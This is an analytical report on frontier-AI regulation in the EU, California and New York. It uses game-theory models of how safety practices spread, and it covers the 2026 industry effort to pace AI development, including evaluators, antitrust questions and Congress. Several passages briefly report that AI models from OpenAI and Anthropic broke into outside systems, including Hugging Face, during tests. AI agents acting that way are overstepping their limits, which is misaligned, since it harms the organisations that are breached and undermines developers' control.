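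California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to write a safety framework, publish it, follow it and review it every year (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. According to the bill-tracking service PolicyRisk, the New York law also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a current disclosure and paid a share of the cost of oversight.

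| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who has the strictest duties | Providers of the most advanced models | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Who decides how to control the risks | The developer, with an official code as a guide | The developer, in its own framework | The developer, in its own framework |
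| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million in the EU, but only $1 million for a violation in California. The EU can also order a company to withdraw a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. New York's legislature set fines of $10 million and $30 million, then cut them to $1 million and $3 million to bring them closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

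Under California's law, a large developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine, a penalty that voluntary pledges lacked. However, the developer can still rewrite its framework to promise less. Within two months of the law taking effect, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause.

### What changed when the dates arrived

The EU published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 to help companies comply with the Act. Companies that sign the code can follow it to show that they comply, and the Commission promised them less paperwork. About 26 companies were among the first to sign (Kroet, 2025, Euronews). *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* reports that Meta refused to sign and that signatories expected lighter scrutiny and smaller fines (Bertuzzi, 2025). Meta must still obey the Act, but it has to show that it complies in another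 way.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral among its signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the list. Mistral signed the code, although by June 2026 it had still not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul. The law may therefore have influenced Mistral more than the voluntary promise did, but a signature alone does not show that the company has changed how it tests its models.

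For the first year, the Commission could only talk to companies about compliance. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining the power to enforce the rules, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Some requests went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined the informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

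Some of these companies may not have been late, since models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to meet this requirement. But the number suggests that a date without penalties had limited effect, as with the Seoul promise. The requests followed a summer in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, so if companies now improve their security, it will be hard to tell how much is due to the law and how much to these accidents.

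California's AI safety law may affect the number of safety frameworks mainly by stopping developers that already have one from dropping it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimated that the law covered about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. All five had published frameworks at least nine months before the law took effect. The four developers without one in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index were Mistral and three Chinese companies. The law also prompted some new disclosure, such as OpenAI's governance framework.

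New York's law has not taken effect yet. Most of the companies it covers already face similar requirements in California, so few are likely to adopt a framework because of it. The disclosure and fee may matter more, because they give the state a way to bar a developer that does not comply.

### How many firms a rule must cover

A law that covers only some firms in an industry can still move all of them to the safe equilibrium. In the ten-firm example, a firm gains −4 + 0.9k million dollars a year by adopting the test if k rivals have adopted it. The table shows the outcome when the law binds only some of the ten firms.

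| Firms bound by the rule | An outsider's gain from joining | Firms that adopt in the end | Total yearly earnings of all ten firms | Fine needed to keep bound firms testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.3 | 3 | 6.9 | More than 2.2 |
| 4 | −0.4 | 4 | 12.8 | More than 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 86.0 | None, once the others have joined |

If the rule binds five firms, each of the others gains 0.5 or more by joining. Once all ten are testing, they will continue even if the government repeals the rule. If the rule binds four firms, nobody else joins, and each of the four would earn 1.3 more by stopping, so they test only while the government enforces the rule. Extending it to a fifth firm would raise the industry's earnings by 73.2 million a year. The government could achieve the same result by paying one outsider slightly more than 0.4 million to join.

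Whether other firms adopt depends on the total number of adopters, including those that adopt without a rule. If a law binds four firms and a fifth already tests its products voluntarily, the remaining five will join. A law that binds only five firms that have already adopted adds no pressure on the rest. California's law is close to this second case, and the remaining leading developers did not follow its five or more established adopters. Either the actual critical mass is higher, or the practice is not worthwhile for those developers even when others adopt it.

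In a prisoner's dilemma where each adopting rival adds only 0.9 to an adopter's earnings, a firm outside the rule won't adopt the test, however many firms the rule covers. Each covered firm loses 0.4 if the rule covers five firms but gains 0.5 if it covers six. Companies might therefore support a broad rule and oppose a narrow one, even though both require the same test.

A small fine may also fail to move firms that expect one another to ignore the law. Suppose the government fines each of the ten firms 1 million dollars a year for not testing and catches every offender. The fine reduces the critical mass from five adopters to four, but a firm that adopts alone is still 3 million dollars worse off than if it paid the fine. "None adopt" therefore remains an equilibrium unless the fine exceeds 4 million dollars.

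Revenue thresholds may leave out important firms too. California requires all developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish transparency reports, but only those with enough revenue to count as large must also publish a framework. This exemption saves start-ups some money, but a small company with weak security may be the easiest target for thieves who want a dangerous model.

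### Developers abroad and open-weight models

A government can reach foreign developers through its own market. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the EU sent its 2026 requests to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, and Arab 48 reports that Chinese companies were among them. Developers anywhere that want European customers must therefore consider the Act.

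The more firms have already adopted, the smaller the market needed to bring in a foreign firm. In the ten-firm example, a foreign firm loses 0.4 million by adopting when four others already have. If staying out would cost it more than that in lost sales, it adopts, and the rest follow. With no adopters, the lost sales would have to exceed 4 million. A medium-sized market could therefore be enough to bring in the remaining firms once four have adopted, even if it is too small to bring in the first.

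Companies may also comply only in the versions they sell where the law applies. This is easy with a filter that blocks dangerous answers, since a developer can switch it off elsewhere. It is harder with a test of the underlying model, because any dangers the developer finds are present wherever the model is sold. Rules that require tests are therefore more likely to influence behaviour abroad than rules that require adjustable safeguards.

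Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes requiring developers to register an advanced AI model with a country's government before selling it there. Developers would confidentially disclose the data and computing power they had used, the tests they had run and the risks they knew of, but would not have to meet a safety standard. Because commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered model, foreign developers would have a reason to register even if the government could not easily punish them. The government could also quickly stop businesses from using a dangerous model by suspending its registration.

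Open-weight models are harder to control because anyone can download their weights. The EU's safety duties apply to the most advanced models even under an open licence, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that the duty to summarise training data also covers openly licensed models. But a regulator that orders a developer to withdraw an open-weight model cannot retrieve the copies already downloaded, so safety rules for these models have to take effect before release.

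A foreign developer that gives its model away may also have few local sales to lose. Penalties for buyers could reach companies that use the model, but not people who run it privately. Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check the registration of a model that it runs only internally. An open-weight model without safeguards, if as capable as the leading commercial models, also weakens the case for costly safeguards elsewhere.

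### When a weak rule makes products less safe

Lawmakers must also decide which companies in a supply chain to regulate. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a supplier that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a use such as medicine or law. The supplier moves first. Each company can improve the product's performance and safety, and they share the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the supplier's model, the finished product or both.

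In the main example, revenue equals the finished product's performance plus its safety, and the companies split it equally. Each improvement costs the company that makes it the square of the improvement's size. Without a rule, each company adds 0.25 to performance and 0.25 to safety, so the finished product has a safety level of 0.5. The table compares this outcome with the outcomes under three possible rules.

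| Rule | Safety added by supplier | Safety added by specialist | Final safety | Supplier's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Finished product must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.388 | 0.228 |
| Supplier's model must reach 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.373 | 0.400 |
| Supplier's model must reach 0.5 and finished product 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.438 | 0.438 |

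The minimum of 0.4 reduces safety even though the product already exceeds it, because it guarantees that the specialist will bring the product up to 0.4 even if the supplier does nothing. By dropping its own safety work, the supplier saves 0.0625 in costs. Final safety falls by 0.1, which costs the supplier 0.05 in revenue, so it gains 0.0125 overall. In this example, any minimum for the specialist between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety. A lower minimum changes nothing, and one slightly above 0.5 increases safety.

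Laufer and colleagues prove that there is always some weak rule for the specialist that backfires if costs have this squared form and both companies would invest in both performance and safety without regulation. Letting the companies negotiate how to share the revenue does not prevent the problem. A weak rule can also backfire if it covers both companies, but not if it covers only the supplier.

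The strict rule in the last row doubles safety and makes both companies better off. The companies could not reach this outcome just by promising it to each other. Once the supplier had raised its model to 0.5, the specialist would earn 0.5 by adding only 0.25 to safety, compared with 0.438 if it kept its promise. The supplier would expect this and do less from the start. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so the rule must remain in force. More generally, if the costs of improving safety and performance don't affect each other too strongly, both companies benefit when both minimums are set slightly above what they would do anyway.

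The model has no competing suppliers, so it can't show whether a rule would bring other developers into a safe equilibrium. It also treats safety as a single number that a regulator can measure, but the three laws mostly require tests, plans and reports. It most clearly implies that regulators should not impose weak rules only on companies that adapt AI models. The EU has so far done the reverse, enforcing duties for suppliers of general-purpose AI models while postponing many of the duties for particular uses.

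### When the date arrives before the standard

The weakness of setting a date in advance is that it may have to be postponed, as happened with the EU AI Act's separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. These rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until technical standards and the bodies that check compliance were ready, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The final amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models.

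Keeping the original date could have forced companies to spend money on methods that were later excluded from the standards. Massachusetts made a similar mistake in 1884 when it required safety couplers before railways had agreed on a compatible design. But postponing the date penalises firms that prepare early. In the ten-firm example, a firm that adopts because it expects the other nine to comply earns 8.6 million a year if they do, but loses 4 million if they all wait for a later date. After one postponement, firms may reasonably wait to see whether the next date will hold.

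Even so, a delay can be worthwhile if firms learn from it. Suppose there are two possible tests and only one works, but nobody knows which. Each test costs a firm 6 million dollars to install, and a year's use shows whether it works. If a regulator orders all ten firms to install the same test immediately, they spend 60 million and have a 50 per cent chance of having to spend another 60 million a year later, so the expected cost is 90 million. If two firms first try one test each, the trials cost 12 million, and the nine firms that lack the working test then install it for 54 million. The total is 66 million, a saving of 24 million.

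However, the trials leave most firms unprotected for a year. An immediate order has a 50 per cent chance of protecting all ten firms during that time, while the trials protect only one. If the benefit is proportional to the number of firms using a working test, waiting loses an average of 40 per cent of a year's benefit. The trials are the better choice if a working test used by every firm is worth less than 60 million a year. If the test would prevent a catastrophe costing far more, the regulator should order one immediately, despite the risk of choosing the wrong one.

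### Gradual use of a risky technology

Economists have studied the value of learning in more detail for risky technologies than for safety practices. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy that can switch to a new technology one sector at a time. The new technology improves faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster occurs, some sectors that have adopted the new technology cannot switch back, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become.

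Society learns about the technology's risk by waiting. If μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous and λ is the rate at which a disastrous technology would produce a disaster, then μ falls at the rate λμ(1 − μ) while no disaster occurs. A sector should adopt the technology when the immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with a harmful technology. Sectors where misuse would do the least damage should therefore adopt first, and others should follow as μ falls.

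In the main example, the technology has a 20 per cent chance of being disastrous, and a disaster would arrive after 20 years on average. Half the sectors using the technology could not switch back, and the yearly damage would be between one and five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2 per cent a year, and society discounts the future at 4 per cent. The formula for when each sector should adopt gives these approximate dates.

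| Growth of the new technology | First sector adopts | Half have adopted | All have adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | Year 18 | Year 35 | Year 43 |
| 3.8% a year | Year 9 | Year 48 | Year 59 |

By year 43, the chance that the technology is disastrous has fallen from 20 per cent to about 3 per cent. The faster-growing technology starts to spread earlier but takes longer to reach every sector. Its greater capability would make a disaster worse, and its high future growth means society loses relatively little by waiting.

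Without regulation, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage from a disaster. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, since the sectors where it is most dangerous to society can be among the most profitable. A tax set separately for each sector could correct both problems. If the government lacks the information to set these taxes, it can ban the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a fixed date and leave the others free to use it.

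These dates depend on uncertain assumptions. The model also assumes that society learns as much by waiting as by using a technology, but people may discover its dangers only through use. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) therefore includes both ways of learning. In this model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology, for example by making a model larger or releasing it to more users, and cannot reverse the decision. The company may know more than the regulator, but it cares too little about the harm to society or too much about its own possible gains.

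They find that the regulator can do well with a simple rule, an adaptive speed limit. At each moment, the regulator works out how far it would scale up the technology if it were in charge, and forbids the company to go further. The company may go more slowly without penalty. As new evidence arrives, the regulator raises the limit or leaves it unchanged.

An example shows why the company's freedom to go slower is useful. Suppose that scaling up a technology would give society a benefit of 10 if it is safe and a harm of 20 if it is dangerous. Society should go ahead only if the chance of danger is below one third. A company that gains 10 but bears only 5 of the harm would go ahead at any chance below two thirds, so without a limit it takes too much risk. But if the regulator allows it to go ahead and it still holds back, it must have evidence that the chance of danger is at least two thirds,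 and society would want it to hold back too.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this limit gives the best guaranteed result for society when the regulator does not know what the company has learned or exactly what it wants. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the limit is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never later have reason to replace with a better one. They leave open where the limits should be and how to enforce them. They think a 2023 call to pause large AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because continued development taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

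### From a risky technology to a safety practice

Both papers concern how quickly companies should adopt a dangerous technology, so their results do not show that safety practices should spread slowly. Delaying a precaution would prolong people's exposure to the dangers that slower adoption of the technology reduces. Acemoglu and Lensman note that if regulation can prevent misuse, faster adoption of the technology may be best. Good safety practices could therefore reduce the need to delay the technology.

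The two models also leave out competition between developers of the same technology. If a rule that slows the technology's use binds only one developer, its rivals may overtake it. The rule should therefore usually apply to all developers from the same date, even though its purpose is to make use of the technology gradual.

Waiting to learn more is valuable when a safety practice is expensive to install, hard to reverse and of uncertain benefit. A company can easily stop filling in a report that proves useless, but it cannot easily recover the cost of redesigning its data centres around a poor security standard. Legislators therefore have less reason to delay rules on reporting and testing, which also produce the evidence needed to judge more expensive measures.

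A law can combine one starting date with requirements that change with new evidence. Congress did this with train brakes in 1903, when it set a minimum share of braked cars for every train and let the Interstate Commerce Commission raise it later. New York's AI law lets a new state office write detailed rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). California's lets a state department recommend new definitions of the models and companies covered, but Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that only the legislature can adopt them. New York can therefore correct a poor rule more quickly, while companies in California can be surer that the rules they prepare for will still apply.

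## The 2026 attempt to slow AI development together

The laws in Europe, California and New York require AI developers to test, plan and report, but none limits how fast a company may develop AI. In the summer and autumn of 2026, employees and then chief executives of the leading American developers called for a slower pace, on the understanding that their rivals would slow down too. By early December they had not agreed on a common pace. Anthropic had delayed one large training run on its own, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices, and an industry standards body was still being planned.

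### From a petition to an essay

On 4 June, Anthropic said it expected to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). The company's main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors.

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list made that day, has 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that there were more than 1,200 by the next day. The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety.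 They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would require, but did not ask any company to slow down.

The signers said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any one company from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called this a classic prisoner's dilemma. But the petition does not show whether each company would keep to a slower pace once the others had adopted it, just as the hockey players' wish for a helmet rule does not show whether each player would wear a helmet once the others did.

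Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI had advanced drastically faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that a more capable group of AI agents as badly behaved as those in the Hugging Face break-in could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting, "employee-like" access.
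- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step immediately. The other two depend on other companies and governments.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Musk, of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), had stayed out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown but wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that the companies needed to pace frontier development. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman also promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI, as Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

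### A standards body and a declaration in Paris

On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its proposed name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and it is modelled on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokers regulate themselves (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026).

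The companies first wanted a body set up jointly with the government. According to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the White House drafted an order to create one, but the plan stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told the three developers to agree on standards among themselves first.

The planned authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting accidents, spell out how companies should carry out their voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. In September its planners had yet to choose a chief executive or decide who could join, and they disagreed about whether it should run its own tests. They expected to leave Meta and many developers of open-weight models out of the first round of evaluations.

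On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. A version published the next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits the company Sakana AI. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. SpaceXAI is on neither list.

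Developers that signed the declaration promised to disclose known risks and to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training. They also promised to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The declaration sets no limit on the pace of development and no shared threshold for unacceptable risk. Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth.

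### What each step contributes

| Date in 2026 | Step | Role in coordination | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic's offer to slow down if rivals do | Conditional promise | Condition not met |
| 28 July | Employees' petition | Statement of preference | Asked no company to slow down |
| 12 September | Endorsements by Altman, Musk and Hassabis | Statement of preference | No common limit |
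| September | Anthropic and OpenAI promise to admit evaluators | Unilateral commitment and means of verification | Partly carried out |
| September | Plan for a standards body | Means of verification | In preparation |
| 9 November | Paris Call | Statement of preference with voluntary promises | No shared limits |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a training delay | Unilateral commitment | In progress |
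| 31 December | White House deadline for hiring outside auditors | Closest to a binding rule | Not yet due |
| December | Bills in Congress | Proposed binding rule | Not yet law |

A company that says it would prefer to slow down can make its rivals more confident that it would cooperate, but it gives up almost nothing by saying so. A promise to slow down if a rival does is stronger, but two such promises do not by themselves start a slowdown. If each company will slow down only after the other has verifiably done so, both can keep their promises while continuing to race. They need to agree on a starting date, or one of them has to go first.

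Evaluators could help with either by telling the other companies whether the first one has really slowed down, but only if they are free to report what they find. If an evaluator sees a secret training run but may not disclose it, rivals remain as uncertain as before.

Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun to admit evaluators. But thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that the developers have not given evaluators the same full access as employees, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. This commitment has therefore gone further than most of the others, but it is incomplete.

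### Whether any company slowed down

The clearest case is Anthropic's delay, which Amodei announced on 30 November. The company moved the start of pretraining, the longest stage of building a model, from November to January. It used the time to protect the new model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, would move over a hundred more, and was continuing smaller research projects. The company would extend the delay if its precautions were not good enough by January.

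According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, it grows by roughly 27 per cent in six weeks. If the whole delay carried through to the finished model, Anthropic's best system would at any given date handle tasks about a fifth shorter than it would have without the delay. That would be a real disadvantage for the company, but a small change for the industry if nobody else slowed down.

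Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained frontier model in research to make the next one more capable. Amodei wants a law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. If each generation of models took 120 days to develop and the wait added its full length to this, a 14-day wait would reduce the pace of development to 90 per cent of its former level, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would reduce it to between 67 and 57 per cent. The real effect would be smaller, since researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

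Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic also put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it could detect misuse better. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. These releases give no sign that Google was holding back alongside Anthropic, though they are weak evidence about its current pace because a company decides to train a model months before releasing it. OpenAI's delays earlier in the year came before Anthropic announced its own and were responses to problems with OpenAI's systems. So one company has measurably postponed a training run for the stated purpose of pacing, but there is no good evidence that the industry as a whole has slowed.

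### Competition law and joint delays

The Sherman Act of 1890, which helped end the southern railway cartel's methods, forbids agreements between competitors "in restraint of trade". As Felstead explains, American courts usually apply the rule of reason, weighing the benefits of such an agreement against its harm to competition. But they condemn some agreements per se, meaning without considering any justification. The standard examples are agreements to fix prices or limit output. A joint pause is in form an agreement to limit output, because the companies promise one another not to develop or release products.

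Even under the rule of reason, a court might refuse to accept safety as a justification. An engineers' association once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the Act is based on the assumption that competition is beneficial. Felstead thinks a court might treat AI more leniently because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any transaction. But a company that lost could have to pay three times the damage it caused, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials don't.

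The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause.

| Arrangement | Legal risk | Use for coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides for itself | Low, since there is no agreement | Low, since rivals may carry on |
| Each company signs a contract with the same auditor, who decides when to pause | Intermediate | Higher, if the auditor can check all of them |
| The companies sign a pause agreement with one another | High | Highest, if they can enforce it |

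The companies face a trade-off because commitments, inspections and penalties make a pause more likely to hold but also make it easier to prove that an agreement exists.

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for a waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on pace (Miller, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, 2026). Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that the company had been talking with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to coordinate on safety (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). They may both be right, because a joint limit on pace stops companies from developing or selling a product, while a shared method of testing does not. The Deccan Chronicle article also says that competition regulators were already signalling scepticism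 about an exemption.

On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. Felstead describes an agreement as the central element of such a case and says that companies that each decide alone have not made one. Agreeing in public that the industry should slow down is different from promising a competitor to do so, although similar statements made over nine hours may look coordinated. Whatever its merits, the lawsuit gives company lawyers a reason to advise against more specific promises.

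A law could remove the problem, because companies that obey the same legal limit are not conspiring. A mandate therefore carries less risk under competition law than a private agreement, even if the companies would comply with either. Felstead also suggests that federal regulators publish guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation they would judge under the rule of reason.

### The charge of an incumbents' cartel

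The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that pacing would mainly benefit the companies that propose it, because new competitors would struggle to pay for compliance and established developers could cut their enormous spending without fear that a rival would overtake them. The article compares the plan to the trade associations that the head of General Electric promoted in the 1930s to keep prices high. It also recalls that railway cartels lobbied for published rates, which made it easier to catch members who secretly undercut the agreed price.

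The comparison with published rates is apt because inspectors who can detect a secret training run would be as useful to a cartel as to a safety agreement. Members of either gain if they all hold back, so the companies' profit from a slowdown would not show whether the public would gain or lose. When the southern railways changed their gauge together, shippers got trains that could run straight through to other networks, but the cartel kept most of its prices unchanged.

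Some supporters reply that the motives are honest. O'Callahan (2026), a programmer who signed the petition, writes in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. This is a fair answer to the claim that the petition was a marketing exercise, but a sincere proposal can still keep out newcomers.

The content of the proposed rules is a better guide to whether the companies are acting as a cartel. Amodei proposes legislation that would cover only companies with models at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt. He would also let states pass stricter laws and keep companies liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they had obeyed the rules. A cartel would be unlikely to ask for either. The planned standards body is easier to accuse of serving a cartel because three large developers are designing it. Developers left out of the first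 round avoid the cost of evaluation but may have no say in standards that later apply to them.

### Whether companies can check themselves

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators without such backing to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that failed to restrain its client Enron. He argues that evaluators who do similar work beside Anthropic's employees for a fraction of the pay will eventually apply for jobs there, while those who earn as much as the employees will depend on the industry's money. The American Conservative adds that METR has funding ties to people close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture,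 a billion dollars over five years.

Amodei accepts much of this. In a passage of his November essay that thezvi quotes, he writes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He wants the law to require embedded evaluators at every frontier developer and to let the authorities block the training or use of models that pose unacceptable risks. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how useful evaluators are when companies admit them voluntarily, before such a law exists. They can find problems that outsiders would miss, and a company that expelled them would attract attention. But the company decides what they may see, so a lack of reported problems is weak evidence that there are none.

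According to Berkowitz, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government and said that otherwise their proposals were "just another bid for regulatory capture". Anthropic's later delay partly met this challenge. But a company that sincerely wants a joint slowdown may still have good reason not to slow down alone.

### Rivals abroad

Critics also object that Chinese developers would catch up while American ones held back. Amodei agrees that if democratic countries slow down on their own by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. In his November essay, he puts that lead at rarely more than six to twelve months, according to Freedom Bunker. But in his September essay, he hoped for "an extra year or two" to improve alignment. By his own figures, the first two steps of his plan would provide at most about half the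 time he wants. To get the rest, the United States would have to widen its lead or persuade China to slow down as well.

Amodei favours both export controls on chips and talks with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a tension between these aims, drawing on a game-theory model of two racing powers by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four cases, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. This ends when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, but cutting its supply of chips does not end it. If the model is right, sharing accident evidence with China could do more for a joint slowdown than tighter controls, which the Chinese newspaper Global Times has already cited as proof of hostile intent.

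Verification would be harder between countries than between companies. The New Indian Express reports that the 1963 test-ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. Satellites could later count missiles, but a data centre looks the same from outside whether its AI is training a successor or answering users' questions.

During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI safety and accidents and to hold further talks (Ayush, 2026, *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks*). The channel could supply the shared evidence that the model requires, but neither country has agreed to slow down.

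### President Trump and Congress

Trump opposed the slowdown within days of Amodei's essay. He called fears about AI a "hoax" and argued that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) and The New Indian Express. Supporters of pacing reply that a country gains nothing by being first to build a system it cannot control. Amodei also argues that coordinated pacing could preserve the American lead, although by his own reasoning the slowdown would have to be shorter than that lead.

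The administration has since accepted some of the checks while still opposing a limit on speed. Amodei says a White House accord recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The deadline is the same for every company, but an auditor can confirm that a company is following its own rules without slowing its AI development.

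The SAFE AI Act is the first of the three main AI bills before Congress or in draft to deal directly with the pace of AI development. It would let a federal testing centre limit how quickly developers increase their models' capabilities. Hashim and colleagues note that most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months. If AI kept improving at the rate Felstead cites, the length of tasks it could complete would grow about 23-fold in that time.

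A presidential veto is a larger obstacle than a filibuster. Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the Congress elected in November. If all of them voted for a bill, they would need four Republican senators to get it past a filibuster. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin reports that 67 per cent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, and that almost 80 per cent of Republicans want safety rules even if they slow development. He still expects an override to be hard at the current level of concern, unless Congress weakens the rules until they are of little use.
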